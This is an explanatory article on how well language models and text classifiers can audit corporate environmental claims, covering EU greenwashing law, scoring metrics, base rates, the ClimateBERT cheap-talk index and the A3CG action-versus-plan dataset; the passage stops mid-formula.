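# How reliable are language models as auditors of claims made by powerful institutions?

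## What it takes to audit a corporate claim

Large companies publish a great deal about their own conduct. The law requires some of this. Companies listed in the United States file a 10-K, the annual report that the Securities and Exchange Commission requires, and the largest companies in the European Union must also report on their effects on people and the environment. Much of the rest is voluntary, from sustainability brochures to the wording on packaging. Few outsiders have time to read it all, and fewer can check it, so researchers, regulators and consumer groups have begun to use language models to pick out claims that are vague, misleading or false. Most of their work so far deals with climate and the environment.

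Automated audits of corporate claims mainly use two kinds of tool. A fine-tuned classifier is usually a small language model that researchers train on labelled examples until it can sort text into fixed categories, such as "specific" and "vague". A large language model (LLM), the kind behind chat assistants, can work without that training because the user describes the task in a prompt. An LLM that scores or compares texts in place of a human assessor is called an LLM judge. The British consumer organisation Which?, working with the consultancy London Economics, prompted an LLM to apply 24 checks to product descriptions on retailers' websites. The checks were drawn from the Green Claims Code, the guidance of Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). A law firm's summary, Lewis Silkin's *Which? study finds widespread breaches of CMA's Green Claims Code* (2025), cautions that somebody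 would still have to investigate whether the claims were true.

An auditor can check thousands of claims without deciding whether any of them is true, because truth is only one of the things an auditor can check, and one of the harder ones.

### Four questions about one pledge

Take an invented cement maker, Corvane, with this passage in its annual report:

> Corvane will be a net-zero company by 2045. We will cut emissions from our kilns by 40% by 2032, against 2020, and we have already achieved a cut of 25%.

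Net zero means a company removes as much greenhouse gas from the air as it still emits, or pays others to. Corvane is the discloser, the institution whose published claims the auditor examines. An auditor can ask whether Corvane's net-zero pledge is specific and consistent with the rest of its report, whether outside evidence supports it, and what Corvane left out.

A statement is specific if it gives concrete details about the company that somebody could later check. Corvane's second sentence is specific because it gives a source of emissions, an amount, a deadline and a baseline year. The first is vague, since "net-zero company" leaves open whether suppliers' emissions count and how much Corvane means to cover with offsets, which are payments for emission cuts elsewhere. A tool can measure specificity from the passage alone, but a very specific claim can still be a lie, and the 40% target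 would be just as specific if Corvane had no means of reaching it.

The tool needs the whole report to judge consistency. Suppose a table 140 pages later gives kiln emissions of 8.0 million tonnes in 2020 and 6.8 million in the latest year, which is a cut of 15%, not the 25% stated in the passage. Or suppose the investment plan includes two new coal-fired kilns due to open in 2031. A classifier that reads one sentence at a time will miss both contradictions. A model that reads the full document can in principle catch them, because the document contains both halves of each contradiction. It still cannot determine which half is wrong, and a careful company can publish a false account that is consistent throughout.

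An auditor needs outside evidence to check Corvane's figures, because a closer reading of the report will not show whether the company misread its meters or made the figures up. In the Volkswagen diesel scandal, for example, the carmaker manipulated emissions data. *Detecting Greenwashing* (Calamai, Balalau and colleagues, 2025) treats that case as the exception, because companies more often leave the data alone and present themselves in too good a light. For Corvane, the auditor would want a government emissions register, the kilns' permits and perhaps satellite measurements. A language model can use such material through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search finds relevant passages and the model answers from them. Its answer can be no better than the collection searched. No document from 2026 can confirm a promise about 2045, so an auditor can only judge whether the plan, the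 money and the record so far make the promise believable.

Some omissions are harder to find than others. If a reporting standard asks for emissions from suppliers and Corvane gives none, a tool that checks the report against the standard can find the gap. But suppose Corvane got its 25% cut by selling its two oldest kilns to a competitor in 2022. The kilns operate as before, and the competitor now reports their emissions. Every figure in Corvane's report may be correct, and the report contains no sign of the sale. To find it, an auditor would need a reason to look, and either the contract or a newspaper story about it.

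From the text alone, a model can determine whether a claim is specific, check much of its consistency, and find the omissions that a checklist anticipates. It cannot determine whether outside evidence supports the claim, and a more capable model couldn't either, because that evidence is not in the text.

### Greenwashing, cheap talk, silence

Greenwashing is misleading the public about environmental conduct or performance through false, vague or selective claims. Cheap talk is the vague kind. It consists of commitments a company can make without risk because they aren't specific enough to hold it to. If Corvane had printed only its first sentence, that would come close. Selective disclosure means reporting favourable facts and omitting unfavourable ones, as with the kiln sale. Greenhushing is saying little or nothing about environmental conduct to avoid scrutiny, and Calamai and colleagues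 link it to tighter regulation and growing reputational risk. It is a problem for any tool that searches for bad claims, because if Corvane deletes the whole passage next year, the tool will have nothing to flag and the company will look cleaner than it did.

Many definitions of greenwashing also require intent. Calamai and colleagues first describe greenwashing as something companies and governments do intentionally, then grant that it often results from error or miscommunication by companies honestly trying to show their efforts. Their survey also cites a review of the accounting and management literature that found no agreed definition beyond a gap between what a company does and what it discloses.

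An auditor can measure the gap between a claim and the facts, but the published wording alone doesn't show whether its author was lying, careless or badly briefed. Evidence of intent is in emails, drafts and meetings. It may also be unclear who wrote the claim. Lewis Silkin point out that brands usually supply retailers with approved wording, that retailers may edit it, and that a brand's corrections can take time to get through. A misleading description in an online shop might therefore be the brand's wording, the shop's edit, or an old version that hasn't been corrected.

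### The law in December 2026

European consumer law does not require proof of intent. According to the European Commission's *Questions & Answers* (2026), a claim is misleading if it is likely to change what the average consumer decides to buy and is either false or likely to deceive them even though its facts are correct. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/825* (2024) added outright bans to this general test and required member states to apply the new rules from 27 September 2026. Some states were still writing them into national law that June, but by November Mesicek's German-language newsletter article *Weniger Vorsprung, mehr Worte* (2026) treated them as in force.

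The main ban is on generic environmental claims. A written or spoken claim is generic if it is not part of a sustainability label and the trader does not explain it clearly and prominently on the same medium. For example, "climate-friendly packaging" is generic, while "100% of energy used to produce this packaging comes from renewable sources" is specific. Traders may make a generic claim only if they can prove recognised excellent environmental performance relevant to the claim, through the EU Ecolabel, an officially recognised national or regional label such as the Nordic Swan or the Blue Angel, or top performance under another EU law. They may no longer make a claim about a whole product or business when it concerns only a part, and they may not call a product climate neutral based on offsets.

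Authorities treat pledges about the future more leniently, judging them case by case. The trader must make public, verifiable commitments in a detailed and realistic plan, with measurable, time-bound targets and the resources to meet them. An independent expert must check progress regularly, and consumers must be able to see the findings.

The line between generic and specific claims is close to the question of specificity, so a text tool ought to be good at drawing it. It would not be good at deciding what is lawful. The words "climate friendly" on a packet are legal if the product holds the right ecolabel, which is a fact about the product, and a specific claim can still be false. Where the words appear matters too. In Corvane's mandatory sustainability report the net-zero pledge typically falls outside these rules, because such reports address investors. In an advertisement to people buying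 bags of cement for a garden wall it falls inside. In a brochure for building firms it is outside again, since the rules cover only dealings with consumers. (This is the European Commission's reading, which it calls preliminary. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the directive with authority.)

A separate EU law, the Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive, covers sustainability reports. The first companies subject to it reported on the 2024 financial year, according to the European Commission's *What the EU is doing and why*. *Directive (EU) 2026/470* (2026) has since narrowed the scope sharply. For financial years starting on or after 1 January 2027, only companies with more than 1,000 employees and a net turnover above €450 million have to report. Until then, the first group must keep reporting, though member states may exempt companies in it that will fall outside the new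 scope. Groups based outside the EU must report from the 2028 financial year if they turn over more than €450 million in the EU and have a subsidiary or branch there that turns over more than €200 million, according to *Scope of application of the CSRD* by the CSSF, Luxembourg's financial regulator.

The European Sustainability Reporting Standards (ESRS) set out what these companies have to disclose. The European Commission adopted a shorter version in July 2026. Linklaters' *EU Commission adopts revised ESRS and voluntary reporting standard* (2026) notes that neither the Parliament nor the Council objected before the September deadline. *Revised ESRS become law*, a notice from XBRL, the consortium behind a digital format for company reports, reports that the revised standards have become law. Companies in scope must use the new version for financial years from 2027.

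In reforming the law, legislators wanted the revised standards to favour numbers over narrative where possible, which leaves less prose for a language model to judge. They also allowed companies to omit more. A company may leave out trade secrets, classified material and information whose publication would seriously harm its commercial position, and it may use estimates for data from its suppliers. Some of the omissions a checklist finds will therefore be legal.

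Outside the EU, the closest thing to a common rulebook is the set of standards from the International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB), which was founded in 2021. Calamai and colleagues class these standards as voluntary, unlike the EU's mandatory ones, and expect them to replace the older climate guidelines of the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures. A company has to follow the ISSB standards only where a government or stock exchange has written them into its own rules.

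### What an assurer can ask for

EU law also requires an outside party to review each mandatory sustainability report, a process known as assurance. Reasonable assurance resembles a full financial audit, while limited assurance is a lighter check. The EU settled for limited assurance, dropping its plan for reasonable assurance standards to spare companies the cost. Legislators gave the Commission until July 2027 to adopt standards for limited assurance. A draft went out for consultation on 12 November 2026, as reported in The Brussels Times' *Corporate sustainability reports face scrutiny as EU drafts oversight standards* (2026).

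Even a limited engagement gives the assurer access that no outside tool has. An assurer at Corvane can ask for fuel invoices and meter readings, recalculate the emissions, question the plant manager, and request the papers on any kiln removed from the books. The assurer would have a fair chance of discovering the 2022 sale. In a limited engagement, though, the assurer does less of this and relies more on questions and plausibility checks, and so concludes only that nothing came to light that suggests a material error. The company under review also pays the assurer, who handles one company at a time.

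A text tool, by contrast, can be used without Corvane's agreement. It can apply the same criteria to ten thousand reports for very little money, but it can work only on what the companies chose to publish. Much of this difference comes from access to documents rather than from whether a human or a machine reads them. If Corvane gave its ledgers to an LLM, the model could do much of the assurer's reading, but it would lack the authority to demand a document that Corvane had not provided.

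### How to score a tool

Researchers test a tool by scoring its output against a ground truth, an answer established independently. Calamai and colleagues found no dataset of verified greenwashing cases, so researchers use a proxy label, something easier to observe, such as vague wording or a later fine. The score then measures how well the tool detects the proxy, which may differ from how well it detects greenwashing.

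Two numbers do most of the work. Precision is the share of flags that are right. Recall is the share of true cases that the tool found. If 50 claims in a pile are misleading and a tool flags 60, of which 45 are truly misleading, its precision is 45/60, or 75%, and its recall is 45/50, or 90%. It is easy to raise either at the expense of the other, so researchers often report the F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two:

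F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 0.82 here. The harmonic mean is used because it stays close to the lower of the two numbers. For example, if 5% of claims are misleading, a tool that flags every claim has perfect recall but 5% precision. The ordinary average of those is 0.525, while the F1 score is under 0.10.

The labels need checking as well. Human annotators usually supply them, and annotators disagree. Inter-annotator agreement measures how far they agree beyond chance, often as Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the disagreement observed with the disagreement that chance would produce:

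alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means full agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Because alpha corrects for chance, it can be near zero even when two people give most statements the same label. Suppose each marks 90 of 100 statements as specific and 10 as vague, and their labels match on 82. Their alpha is about zero, because labels assigned at random in those proportions would also match on about 82 (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82). Calamai and colleagues report low agreement on this kind of task, telling specific commitments from vague ones. Where annotators cannot agree, a high score for the tool may show only that it has learned its annotators' labelling habits.

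### Why a good tool can be wrong most of the time

Suppose a tool catches 90% of misleading claims and clears 90% of sound ones. How often is a flag right? That depends on how common misleading claims are in the pile, a quantity known as the base rate. For 1,000 claims:

| Share of claims that are misleading | Misleading claims flagged | Sound claims flagged | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
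| 5% | 45 of 50 | 95 of 950 | 32% | 0.47 |
| 20% | 180 of 200 | 80 of 800 | 69% | 0.78 |
| 50% | 450 of 500 | 50 of 500 | 90% | 0.90 |

The tool is the same in every row. At a base rate of 5%, 1,000 claims include 950 sound ones and 50 misleading ones. The tool wrongly flags 95 of the sound claims and correctly flags 45 of the misleading ones, so about two flags in three are false accusations. To reach 90% precision at that base rate without losing recall, it could wrongly flag only 5 of the sound claims, which means clearing about 99.5% of them.

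Whether 32% is good enough depends on how the flags are used. About a third of the 140 flagged claims are misleading, compared with one in twenty of all the claims, and only five misleading claims were missed. That makes the flags a useful filter for an investigator, but publishing them as a list of offenders would be indefensible, because about two-thirds of the flagged claims are not misleading.

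The example also shows why published scores can overstate how well a tool will work in practice. Calamai and colleagues note that many experiments use curated datasets with roughly equal numbers of each category. Those datasets correspond to the bottom row of the table, but the same tool may be used on material that belongs in the top row.

Judging by official sweeps, real claims seem to belong in the bottom row. Calamai and colleagues report that the Australian Competition & Consumer Commission looked at 247 businesses in October 2022 and found misleading environmental claims at 57% of them. They do not say how the businesses were selected. A consumer regulator has good reason to start with trades where green claims are common, so the 57% is not a reliable estimate for Australian businesses in general.

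The CMA announced that it would coordinate the other sweep, an international check of randomly selected websites, with members of the International Consumer Protection Enforcement Network (ICPEN) between 9 and 20 November 2020. ICPEN's notice, *Global sweep finds 40% of firms’ green claims could be misleading*, gives an interim result of 40% of claims. A fuller account in Energy Live News, *Around 40% of businesses' online green claims could be misleading* (2021), gives the result by website instead. Of almost 500 websites, four in ten appeared to use tactics that could be misleading. The sites sold things like clothes, cosmetics and food and may not resemble annual reports, and "could be misleading" is a suspicion rather than a finding.

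The sweeps counted websites and businesses, but a tool flags individual claims, and this difference greatly affects estimates of how often its flags are right. Suppose each site carried ten green claims. If every offending site had just one misleading claim, 4% of all claims would be misleading, and the tool in the table would be right in 27% of its flags. If every claim on the offending sites were misleading, those figures would be 40% and 86%. Both cases fit the published result.

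## ClimateBERT and the index of vague climate commitments

The best-known attempt to measure vagueness in corporate climate reports began in 2021, when four researchers in Germany and Switzerland released ClimateBERT, a language model trained on climate text. They later used it to build an index of vague climate commitments, or "cheap talk". ClimateBERT is tiny by the standards of December 2026, but researchers still use its classifiers, and some have applied the index to reports rewritten by AI.

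### How the model learned climate language

Webersinke, Kraus and colleagues (2021) built ClimateBert by further training DistilRoBERTa, a compressed model of general English, on 2,046,523 paragraphs about the climate. About half came from news articles, and the rest was split about evenly between abstracts of research papers and the climate and sustainability reports of more than 600 companies. This stage needed no human labels because the model learned by predicting randomly hidden words from the surrounding text.

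The extra training cut the model's loss, a measure of how badly it guesses the hidden words, from 2.238 to 1.157. The gains on practical tasks were much smaller. In deciding whether a paragraph concerned the climate, the best version raised the F1 score from 0.986 to 0.991. Webersinke and colleagues present this as a 35.71% cut in the error rate, from 0.014 to 0.009, but the gain was half a percentage point on a task that the general model could already do.

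To turn a model that guesses hidden words into a classifier, researchers add a small output layer and train it on paragraphs that people have labelled. The labelled sets here were modest. *Climate-Eval* (Kurfalı, Zahra and colleagues, 2025) lists 1,300 training paragraphs for recognising commitments and 1,000 for telling specific ones from vague ones.

### From paragraphs to an index

In slides for *How Cheap Talk in Climate Disclosures Relates to Climate Initiatives, Corporate Emissions* (*Journal of Banking & Finance*, 2024), Bingler, Kraus and colleagues describe three classifiers that they built on ClimateBERT and use in sequence. The first keeps paragraphs about the climate. The second keeps those that contain commitments or actions, meaning targets for the future or steps already taken, so a "commitment" in this index can be something the company did last year. The third sorts the remaining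 paragraphs into specific and non-specific. According to Calamai and colleagues, a paragraph is specific if it includes clear, tangible, firm-specific details relevant to the company's operations, strategy or objectives.

The Cheap Talk Index (CTI) for company i in year t is then

CTI(i,t) = |COMMIT ∩ NONSPEC|(i,t) / |COMMIT|(i,t)

COMMIT is the set of commitment paragraphs in that year's report and NONSPEC is the set of those that are non-specific, so the index is the share of commitment paragraphs that are vague. It runs from 0 (all specific) to 1 (all vague). Bingler and colleagues computed it for 14,584 annual reports covering the financial years 2010 to 2020, from the roughly 1,500 companies in the MSCI World, a stock index of large firms in developed countries.

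The index is calculated from whole paragraphs. The net-zero pledge of Corvane, the invented cement maker, is vague on its own, but the same paragraph contains a dated target for its kilns, so by the rule the whole paragraph should count as specific. Because the index is a share, it also doesn't measure how much a company promises. A company that makes only two commitments, both precise, gets a perfect 0. A company that makes no commitments has no index, since the formula would divide by zero.

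### Why mistakes pull companies towards the middle

Suppose 26 of the 40 commitment paragraphs in Corvane's report are non-specific, so its true index is 26/40, or 0.65. If the classifier mislabels a fifth of each kind, then on average it correctly labels 20.8 of the 26 non-specific paragraphs and wrongly labels 2.8 of the 14 specific ones as non-specific. The measured index is then 23.6/40, or 0.59.

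The two kinds of mistake don't cancel, because Corvane has more vague paragraphs to lose than specific ones to add. For a company with mostly specific commitments it goes the other way: a true index of 0.10 reads 0.26. In general, if the classifier misses a fraction *a* of the vague paragraphs and wrongly flags a fraction *b* of the specific ones, then on average

measured index = b + (1 − a − b) × true index

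With *a* and *b* both at 0.2, the measured index is 0.2 plus 0.6 times the true one. A company with a true index of 0.5 keeps that score, and every other company's score moves towards 0.5. The gap between any two companies shrinks to 60% of its real size, so the worst and best companies both look more average than they are. If the classifier errs more in one direction, the scores still move closer together, but around a value other than 0.5.

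Anyone who knew *a* and *b* could reverse the formula to recover the original value, (0.59 − 0.2) / 0.6 = 0.65. But finding *a* and *b* requires a set of correct labels for comparison.

Mistakes earlier in the sequence also affect the index. Calamai and colleagues report an F1 of 81% for the commitment classifier. Suppose it wrongly lets in ten paragraphs that discuss the climate in general but commit Corvane to nothing, and nine of them are vague. The index then rises from 26/40 (0.65) to 35/50 (0.70), even if every specificity label is right.

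### What a score means when people disagree

The specificity classifier is the weak point of the index. Calamai and colleagues report an F1 of 77% for it. A support vector machine, an older classification method, reached 75% using only counts of the words in each paragraph, and 76% with ELMo, an earlier language model. The published test set has only 320 paragraphs, so a two-point gap amounts to about six paragraphs and could easily be due to chance. Most of the usable signal seems to come from which words a paragraph contains, regardless of their order.

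Agreement between the human labellers was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.17. If they used the two labels equally often, any two of them gave the same label to about 58 or 59 paragraphs in every 100, compared with 50 expected by chance.

How to interpret a classifier's score of 77% against labels like these depends on why the labellers disagreed. Suppose every paragraph really is either specific or vague, and the labellers sometimes make mistakes. To produce an alpha of 0.17, each would have to be right about 71% of the time. A majority vote among five such labellers would be right about 84% of the time, because their mistakes partly cancel out. The pooled labels would then be decent, and a classifier that matched them fairly well would be detecting a real distinction. It might even be more accurate than a single labeller.

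But suppose the labellers had different ideas of what "specific" means. One wants a number and a date, another accepts a named project, and a third asks whether the detail matters to the business. Then there is no right answer for the vote to approach. The pooled label records which idea had more supporters on the panel, and the F1 score measures how well the classifier reproduces that panel's labels. These two cases can't be told apart from alpha alone. Calamai and colleagues lean towards the second, suggesting that the task may not be well defined. The wording of the rule gives them some support, since "clear" and "tangible" are matters of degree.

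A reasonable defence of the index is that it averages over many paragraphs, so no single label has to be right. If the classifier makes independent mistakes on one paragraph in five, chance typically shifts the index by about 0.06 in either direction for a company with 40 commitment paragraphs, but by only 0.02 for one with 400. Comparing thousands of reports averages out more of this random error, just as a large survey can find a real difference between two towns even though individual answers are unreliable.

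Averaging reduces only errors that are unrelated to who wrote the paragraph. If the classifier treats any number as a sign of specificity, a company whose writers use many numbers will get a low index every year. Longer reports won't correct that, or undo the pull towards the middle. The index is therefore more reliable for comparing large groups of companies than for ranking Corvane against a rival, though even a difference between groups may come from house style.

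### What the index showed about companies

The Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD) invited companies to declare public support for its voluntary guidelines. Bingler and colleagues found that supporters' climate commitments were vaguer than those of other companies, though they had expected supporters to write less vaguely to signal that they were serious. Over 2010 to 2020, with adjustments for sector and year, supporters scored between 0.025 and 0.085 higher on the index, depending on the statistical model. In a report with 40 commitment paragraphs, that is one to three more vague ones. For 2017 to 2020 alone, supporters' estimated scores were still higher, but three of the five estimates were not statistically significant at the 5% level.

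The real gap may be wider, since errors that pull companies towards the middle also shrink the differences between groups. Even so, the team's plain-language account for the investor network PRI made a stronger claim than the results support. It called voluntary initiatives without a concrete plan and follow-through "nothing more than cheap talk". The regressions showed only that the precision of a company's commitments had no statistically reliable link with declaring support for the guidelines, or with announcing a target for verification by the Science Based Targets initiative, an outside body that checks corporate climate targets.

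Climate Action 100+ is a coalition of investors that presses companies with very high emissions to cut them. Its target companies scored 0.036 to 0.064 lower on the index than others, meaning their commitments were less vague. In the 2022 working paper of the same title, Leippold, Bingler and colleagues wrote that this kind of engagement "effectively" reduces cheap talk, which is a causal claim. But the coalition chose big companies that regulators and journalists were already watching, and these companies may have had reason to write precisely anyway. The result holds when the team compares one year's wording with the previous year's list of targets, which helps establish the order of events but doesn't rule out this other explanation.

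Over the full period, the index of vague commitments had no reliable relation to growth in emissions. From 2017 to 2020, however, companies with a higher index increased their total emissions faster. For emissions from a company's own operations and the energy it buys (Scopes 1 and 2), only one of two estimates showed a reliable relation. The result is clearest for total emissions, but these include Scope 3, the emissions of suppliers and customers, which are the least certain data because providers often have to estimate them.

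The team measured bad press using records from RepRisk, a firm that collects news of environmental incidents, and weighted each incident by severity, novelty and reach. Companies with more controversy in a given year also had a higher index that year. A higher index was also associated with more controversy the following year, but this link was statistically significant at the 5% level only in 2017 to 2020, not over the full period. Companies might respond to scandals with vague pledges, or vague pledges might be a symptom of poor management that leads to scandals, or both might be true. In some estimates, companies that wrote more about the climate also had more controversies the following year, so vagueness may not be the only feature of their reports associated with controversy.

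### Narratives, targets and emissions at 828 firms

Hassani, Bahini and Mushtaq (2025), in *Discourse vs emissions*, applied the same ClimateBERT classifiers to 828 companies listed in the United States. They took one recent document from each company, mostly sustainability reports from 2023 and 2024, and kept the paragraphs that contained climate keywords. The classifiers labelled each paragraph for commitment, specificity, tone and targets. The researchers then gave each company a yes or a no instead of calculating an index. A company was "committed" if more than 40% of its paragraphs were commitments, and "specific" if more than 40% were specific. The threshold for targets was 30%.

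By this measure, 86.5% of the companies were committed, 77.6% were specific, and 82.6% had some target for cutting emissions or reaching net zero. The split between the two kinds of target is unreliable because, as Hassani and colleagues describe their rule, a report in which only net-zero paragraphs meet the threshold is labelled "reduction", and vice versa. The traits were only loosely related, with a rank correlation of 0.33 between commitment and specificity and 0.34 between specificity and targets, where 1 is a perfect match.

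All of the companies with the highest direct emissions were specific, compared with 66.3% of those with the lowest. Company size probably explains part of this, since the share also rose from 68.5% among the smallest companies by market value to 95.2% among the largest. Hassani and colleagues had predicted that heavy emitters would make vague commitments or none, and they count the prediction as supported because heavy emitters' targets fell short of their talk. But their own figures on vagueness show the opposite, which is more consistent with the earlier result for Climate Action 100+, where large emitters also wrote more precisely.

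They also found that 59 of the 112 "non-committed" companies had targets, and suggest that such companies may be copying their peers or making symbolic gestures. The thresholds could also produce this result. The classifier defines a target as a kind of commitment, so if 35% of a report's paragraphs state a target and no others contain a commitment, 35% of its paragraphs count as commitments. That is above the 30% threshold for targets but below the 40% threshold for commitments, so the company is classified as having a target but no commitment.

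I would be similarly careful with their main conclusion, that companies imitate one another's reports. 

The evidence for imitation is that reports from very different companies look much alike. Some imitation is likely, but the method would make companies look alike even without it. Under a yes-or-no label, a report with 41% specific paragraphs counts the same as one with 95%. And if the classifier mislabels one paragraph in five, as in the earlier example, a company whose true share is only 34% will score just over 40% and count as specific.

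Hassani and colleagues also tried to estimate companies' emissions from the text labels and concluded that this was not feasible without performance data. This negative result is useful because the emissions figures were their only check from outside the text, since their "targets" came from a classifier applied to the same reports.

### What has replaced ClimateBERT

ClimateBERT's direct successor came out in September 2026, from a group that includes Markus Leippold, one of ClimateBERT's four creators. For *Climate-ModernBERT*, Yu, Raj and colleagues (2026) continued training a newer small model on 6.42 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of academic, web and machine-written climate text. They then fine-tuned old and new models on the same labelled paragraphs. On specificity, ClimateBERT had an F1 score of 67.8 and the best new version 71.5. The newer model without the extra training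 on climate text scored 67.3, almost the same as ClimateBERT. These scores are for one category only, so they can't be compared with the earlier 77.

That is a small gain over five years. The version that did best on specificity was also worse than ClimateBERT at recognising commitments, scoring 59.5 to ClimateBERT's 70.9. The index relies on both tasks, so anyone rebuilding it would do better to use a separate model for each.

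Kurfalı and colleagues prompted two open LLMs, Mistral 24B and Llama-3.3 70B, to do the specificity task without fine-tuning. Both had an F1 score, this time averaged over the two categories, of 0.75 with no examples and 0.79 with five. Kurfalı and colleagues left out GPT-4 and Claude because of the cost, and Yu and colleagues tested only small models, so neither comparison shows how well the frontier models of late 2026 would do.

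A stronger model may not score much higher on these labels. Even if the labellers' disagreements were only slips, a perfect judge would match the majority vote of five labellers about 84% of the time, and the other 16% would be the panel's errors. If the labellers meant different things by the word, it isn't clear what a perfect judge would be. Calamai and colleagues would like researchers to find a more objective way to separate specific statements from vague ones. One way is to ask narrower questions that two people reading Corvane's pledge ought to be able to agree on, such as whether the paragraph gives an amount, a deadline or a baseline year.

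## Telling actions from promises on topics a model has not seen

*Towards Robust ESG Analysis Against Greenwashing Risks* (Ong, Mao and colleagues, 2025) introduces A3CG, a dataset for identifying whether a company is describing something it has done, something it plans to do, or neither. (ESG stands for environmental, social and governance.) The paper also tests whether a model can still make this distinction on topics it has not seen.

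The dataset has 2,004 statements from sustainability reports by companies listed in Singapore, covering 2017 to 2022. In each statement, annotators marked every aspect, a phrase that names a sustainability goal, activity or thing. They then gave each aspect one of three action labels:

| Label | Meaning | Statement | Aspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implemented | The company says it has acted | The company has "embarked on conservation efforts" beyond its oil palm plantations | conservation efforts |
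| Planning | The company commits to act | "We will continue to maintain or lower our energy and water consumption" | energy and water consumption |
| Indeterminate | It is unclear whether or how the company will act | "Biodiversity conservation efforts shaping up across plants" | biodiversity conservation efforts |

About a third of the statements contain no aspect, and the right answer for those is "no aspect". The rest contain 2,723 aspects, of which 1,459 are labelled implemented, 885 indeterminate and 379 planning. One statement can contain several aspects with different labels, so this gives more detail than a classifier that assigns one label to a whole paragraph. By these rules, Corvane's net-zero pledge and 40% target would count as planning, and its 25% cut as implemented.

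As the net-zero pledge shows, the labels don't measure specificity. The dataset classes "We are committed to foster a non-discriminatory workplace environment" as planning, although it gives no amount, date or method. One company's report that it generated about 936,000 tonnes of sludge is labelled "indeterminate", because the guidelines reserve the other two labels for steps that improve sustainability. The National University of Singapore, where several of the researchers work, describes "indeterminate" as the label that often flags greenwashing. It does catch evasive wording, but an auditor who counted these labels would also penalise companies for publishing plain figures. Ong and colleagues are more careful and write that A3CG is not designed to detect greenwashing definitively.

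The five annotators were doctoral or postdoctoral researchers in sustainability and practised until they labelled at least 95% of trial statements correctly. They settled doubtful cases by discussion or majority vote, and three verifiers checked a fifth of the rest. This should make the labels more consistent than those in ClimateBERT's specificity set, where agreement was barely above chance. But Ong and colleagues report no alpha for agreement between annotators, and training people to follow a guideline doesn't show that another team would have labelled the statements the same way.

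### When the vagueness moves to another subject

Suppose a regulator trains a tool on statements about emissions, and Corvane's writers notice that it flags their vague climate pledges. They could write precisely about the kilns and make vague pledges about wildlife at the quarries instead. If the tool had learned to look for tonnes of carbon dioxide rather than to tell actions from promises, it would miss the wildlife pledges.

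Cross-category generalization is the ability to do the same task on subjects that were absent from training. To measure it, Ong and colleagues sorted the aspects into ten topics and split the data in three different ways, each leaving three or four topics out of training. In the first split, the training statements cover topics such as workplaces, safety and governance, but not emissions, waste or resource use. Each split has 850 training statements and two tests of 270 new statements, one on the "seen" topics and one on the unseen ones.

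The companies in the dataset were not trying to evade this tool. The test therefore measures how well the tool works when the topic changes, which is only part of what changes when a company rewrites its report to avoid being caught.

### What the drop consists of

Ong and colleagues compared models that they trained on A3CG with LLMs that they only prompted. T5 is a small general language model with 220 million parameters. GRACE and CONTRASTE are systems for analysing customer reviews, where the task is to pair each feature of a product with praise or complaint, and the team adapted them to pair aspects with actions. The prompted models all date from 2024. The scores are F1, out of 100, averaged over the three splits:

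| Model | Seen topics | Unseen topics | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5, trained | 64.90 | 41.12 | −23.78 |
| CONTRASTE, trained | 67.47 | 46.34 | −21.13 |
| GRACE, trained | 61.96 | 47.51 | −14.45 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with examples | 42.95 | 42.03 | −0.92 |
| DeepSeek V3, prompted without examples | 41.96 | 41.08 | −0.88 |
| GPT-4o, prompted with examples | 39.42 | 40.41 | +0.99 |
| Llama 3 70B, prompted with examples | 30.56 | 32.69 | +2.13 |

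The prompted models barely change because nobody had trained them on either set of topics. That makes them a useful control. If the unseen statements were simply harder, the prompted models would have done worse on them too, so the drop in the trained models comes from what they learned, or failed to learn, in training. (The examples in the prompts came from the same topics as the test, so those models did get a glimpse of the "unseen" subjects.)

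The scores are also inflated because a correct "no aspect" answer counts as a hit. In the first unseen test, 94 statements have no aspect and the others contain 327 aspects. A program that always answered "no aspect" would be right in 94 of its 270 answers and would find 94 of the 421 correct ones, for an F1 of 2 × 94 / (270 + 421), or 27%. Its average is also about 27% on both the three unseen tests and the seen ones. T5 scores 38 points above this baseline on familiar topics but only 14 above it on new ones. Llama 3 without examples scored 20.67 on new topics, which is below the baseline.

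Most of the drop seems to come from aspects that the models fail to find. When T5 moves to new topics, its aspect-finding score falls from 75.75 to 46.51. Dividing its overall score by this one gives the share of correct finds that also had the right action label, which is about 86% on familiar topics and 88% on new ones. Both shares include "no aspect" answers, which need no label and raise the second figure more, but there is no sign that T5 becomes much worse at telling actions from plans. In one case, models trained without the emissions topic missed the phrase "carbon emissions" in a sentence about a delivery fleet. This is a problem for an auditor, because Corvane's wildlife passage would mostly be missing from the output, and nobody would know to check it.

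The prompted models made a different mistake, often treating hedged or unattributed language as firm action. One company wrote that its building projects would cut emissions by almost 95,000 tonnes a year once all were complete, and the LLMs labelled the cut as implemented. They did the same when a company said it had reduced or removed its earlier safety measures. Some of the official labels are debatable. A company that had "implemented sustainable measures" for water "where possible" was labelled "indeterminate", though a reasonable reader might say it had done something. Training on A3CG can teach a model such conventions, but the prompted models had to infer them from a short description.

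### Arranging statements from vague to concrete

Braun, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Language Models for Robust Greenwashing Detection*, tried to improve performance on new topics by changing how a model represents statements internally. A language model turns each statement into a long list of numbers, which can be pictured as a point in space. Ordinary fine-tuning rewards correct answers and affects the arrangement of these points only indirectly. Their method, COGLM, adds an earlier stage that trains the arrangement directly.

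This stage starts with contrastive learning. It takes one statement, called the anchor, pulls it towards statements that share a label with it, and pushes it away from the others. With one matching statement *p* and one non-matching statement *n*, the penalty for anchor *a* is

loss = −log [ exp(s(a,p)/τ) / (exp(s(a,p)/τ) + exp(s(a,n)/τ)) ]

Here *s* is the similarity of two points, which is 1 when they lie in the same direction, and τ is a setting called the temperature, which is 0.07 for T5. If *p* and *n* both have a similarity of 0.8 to the anchor, the penalty is 0.69. If *n*'s similarity drops to 0.6, the penalty falls to 0.06. In practice the sums run over several statements of each kind.

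Contrastive learning treats every mismatch alike. For a statement about a finished project, a plan is as wrong as an empty phrase. The ordinal ranking objective adds a scale that runs from indeterminate through planning to implemented:

loss = max(0, D₊ − D₋ + m)

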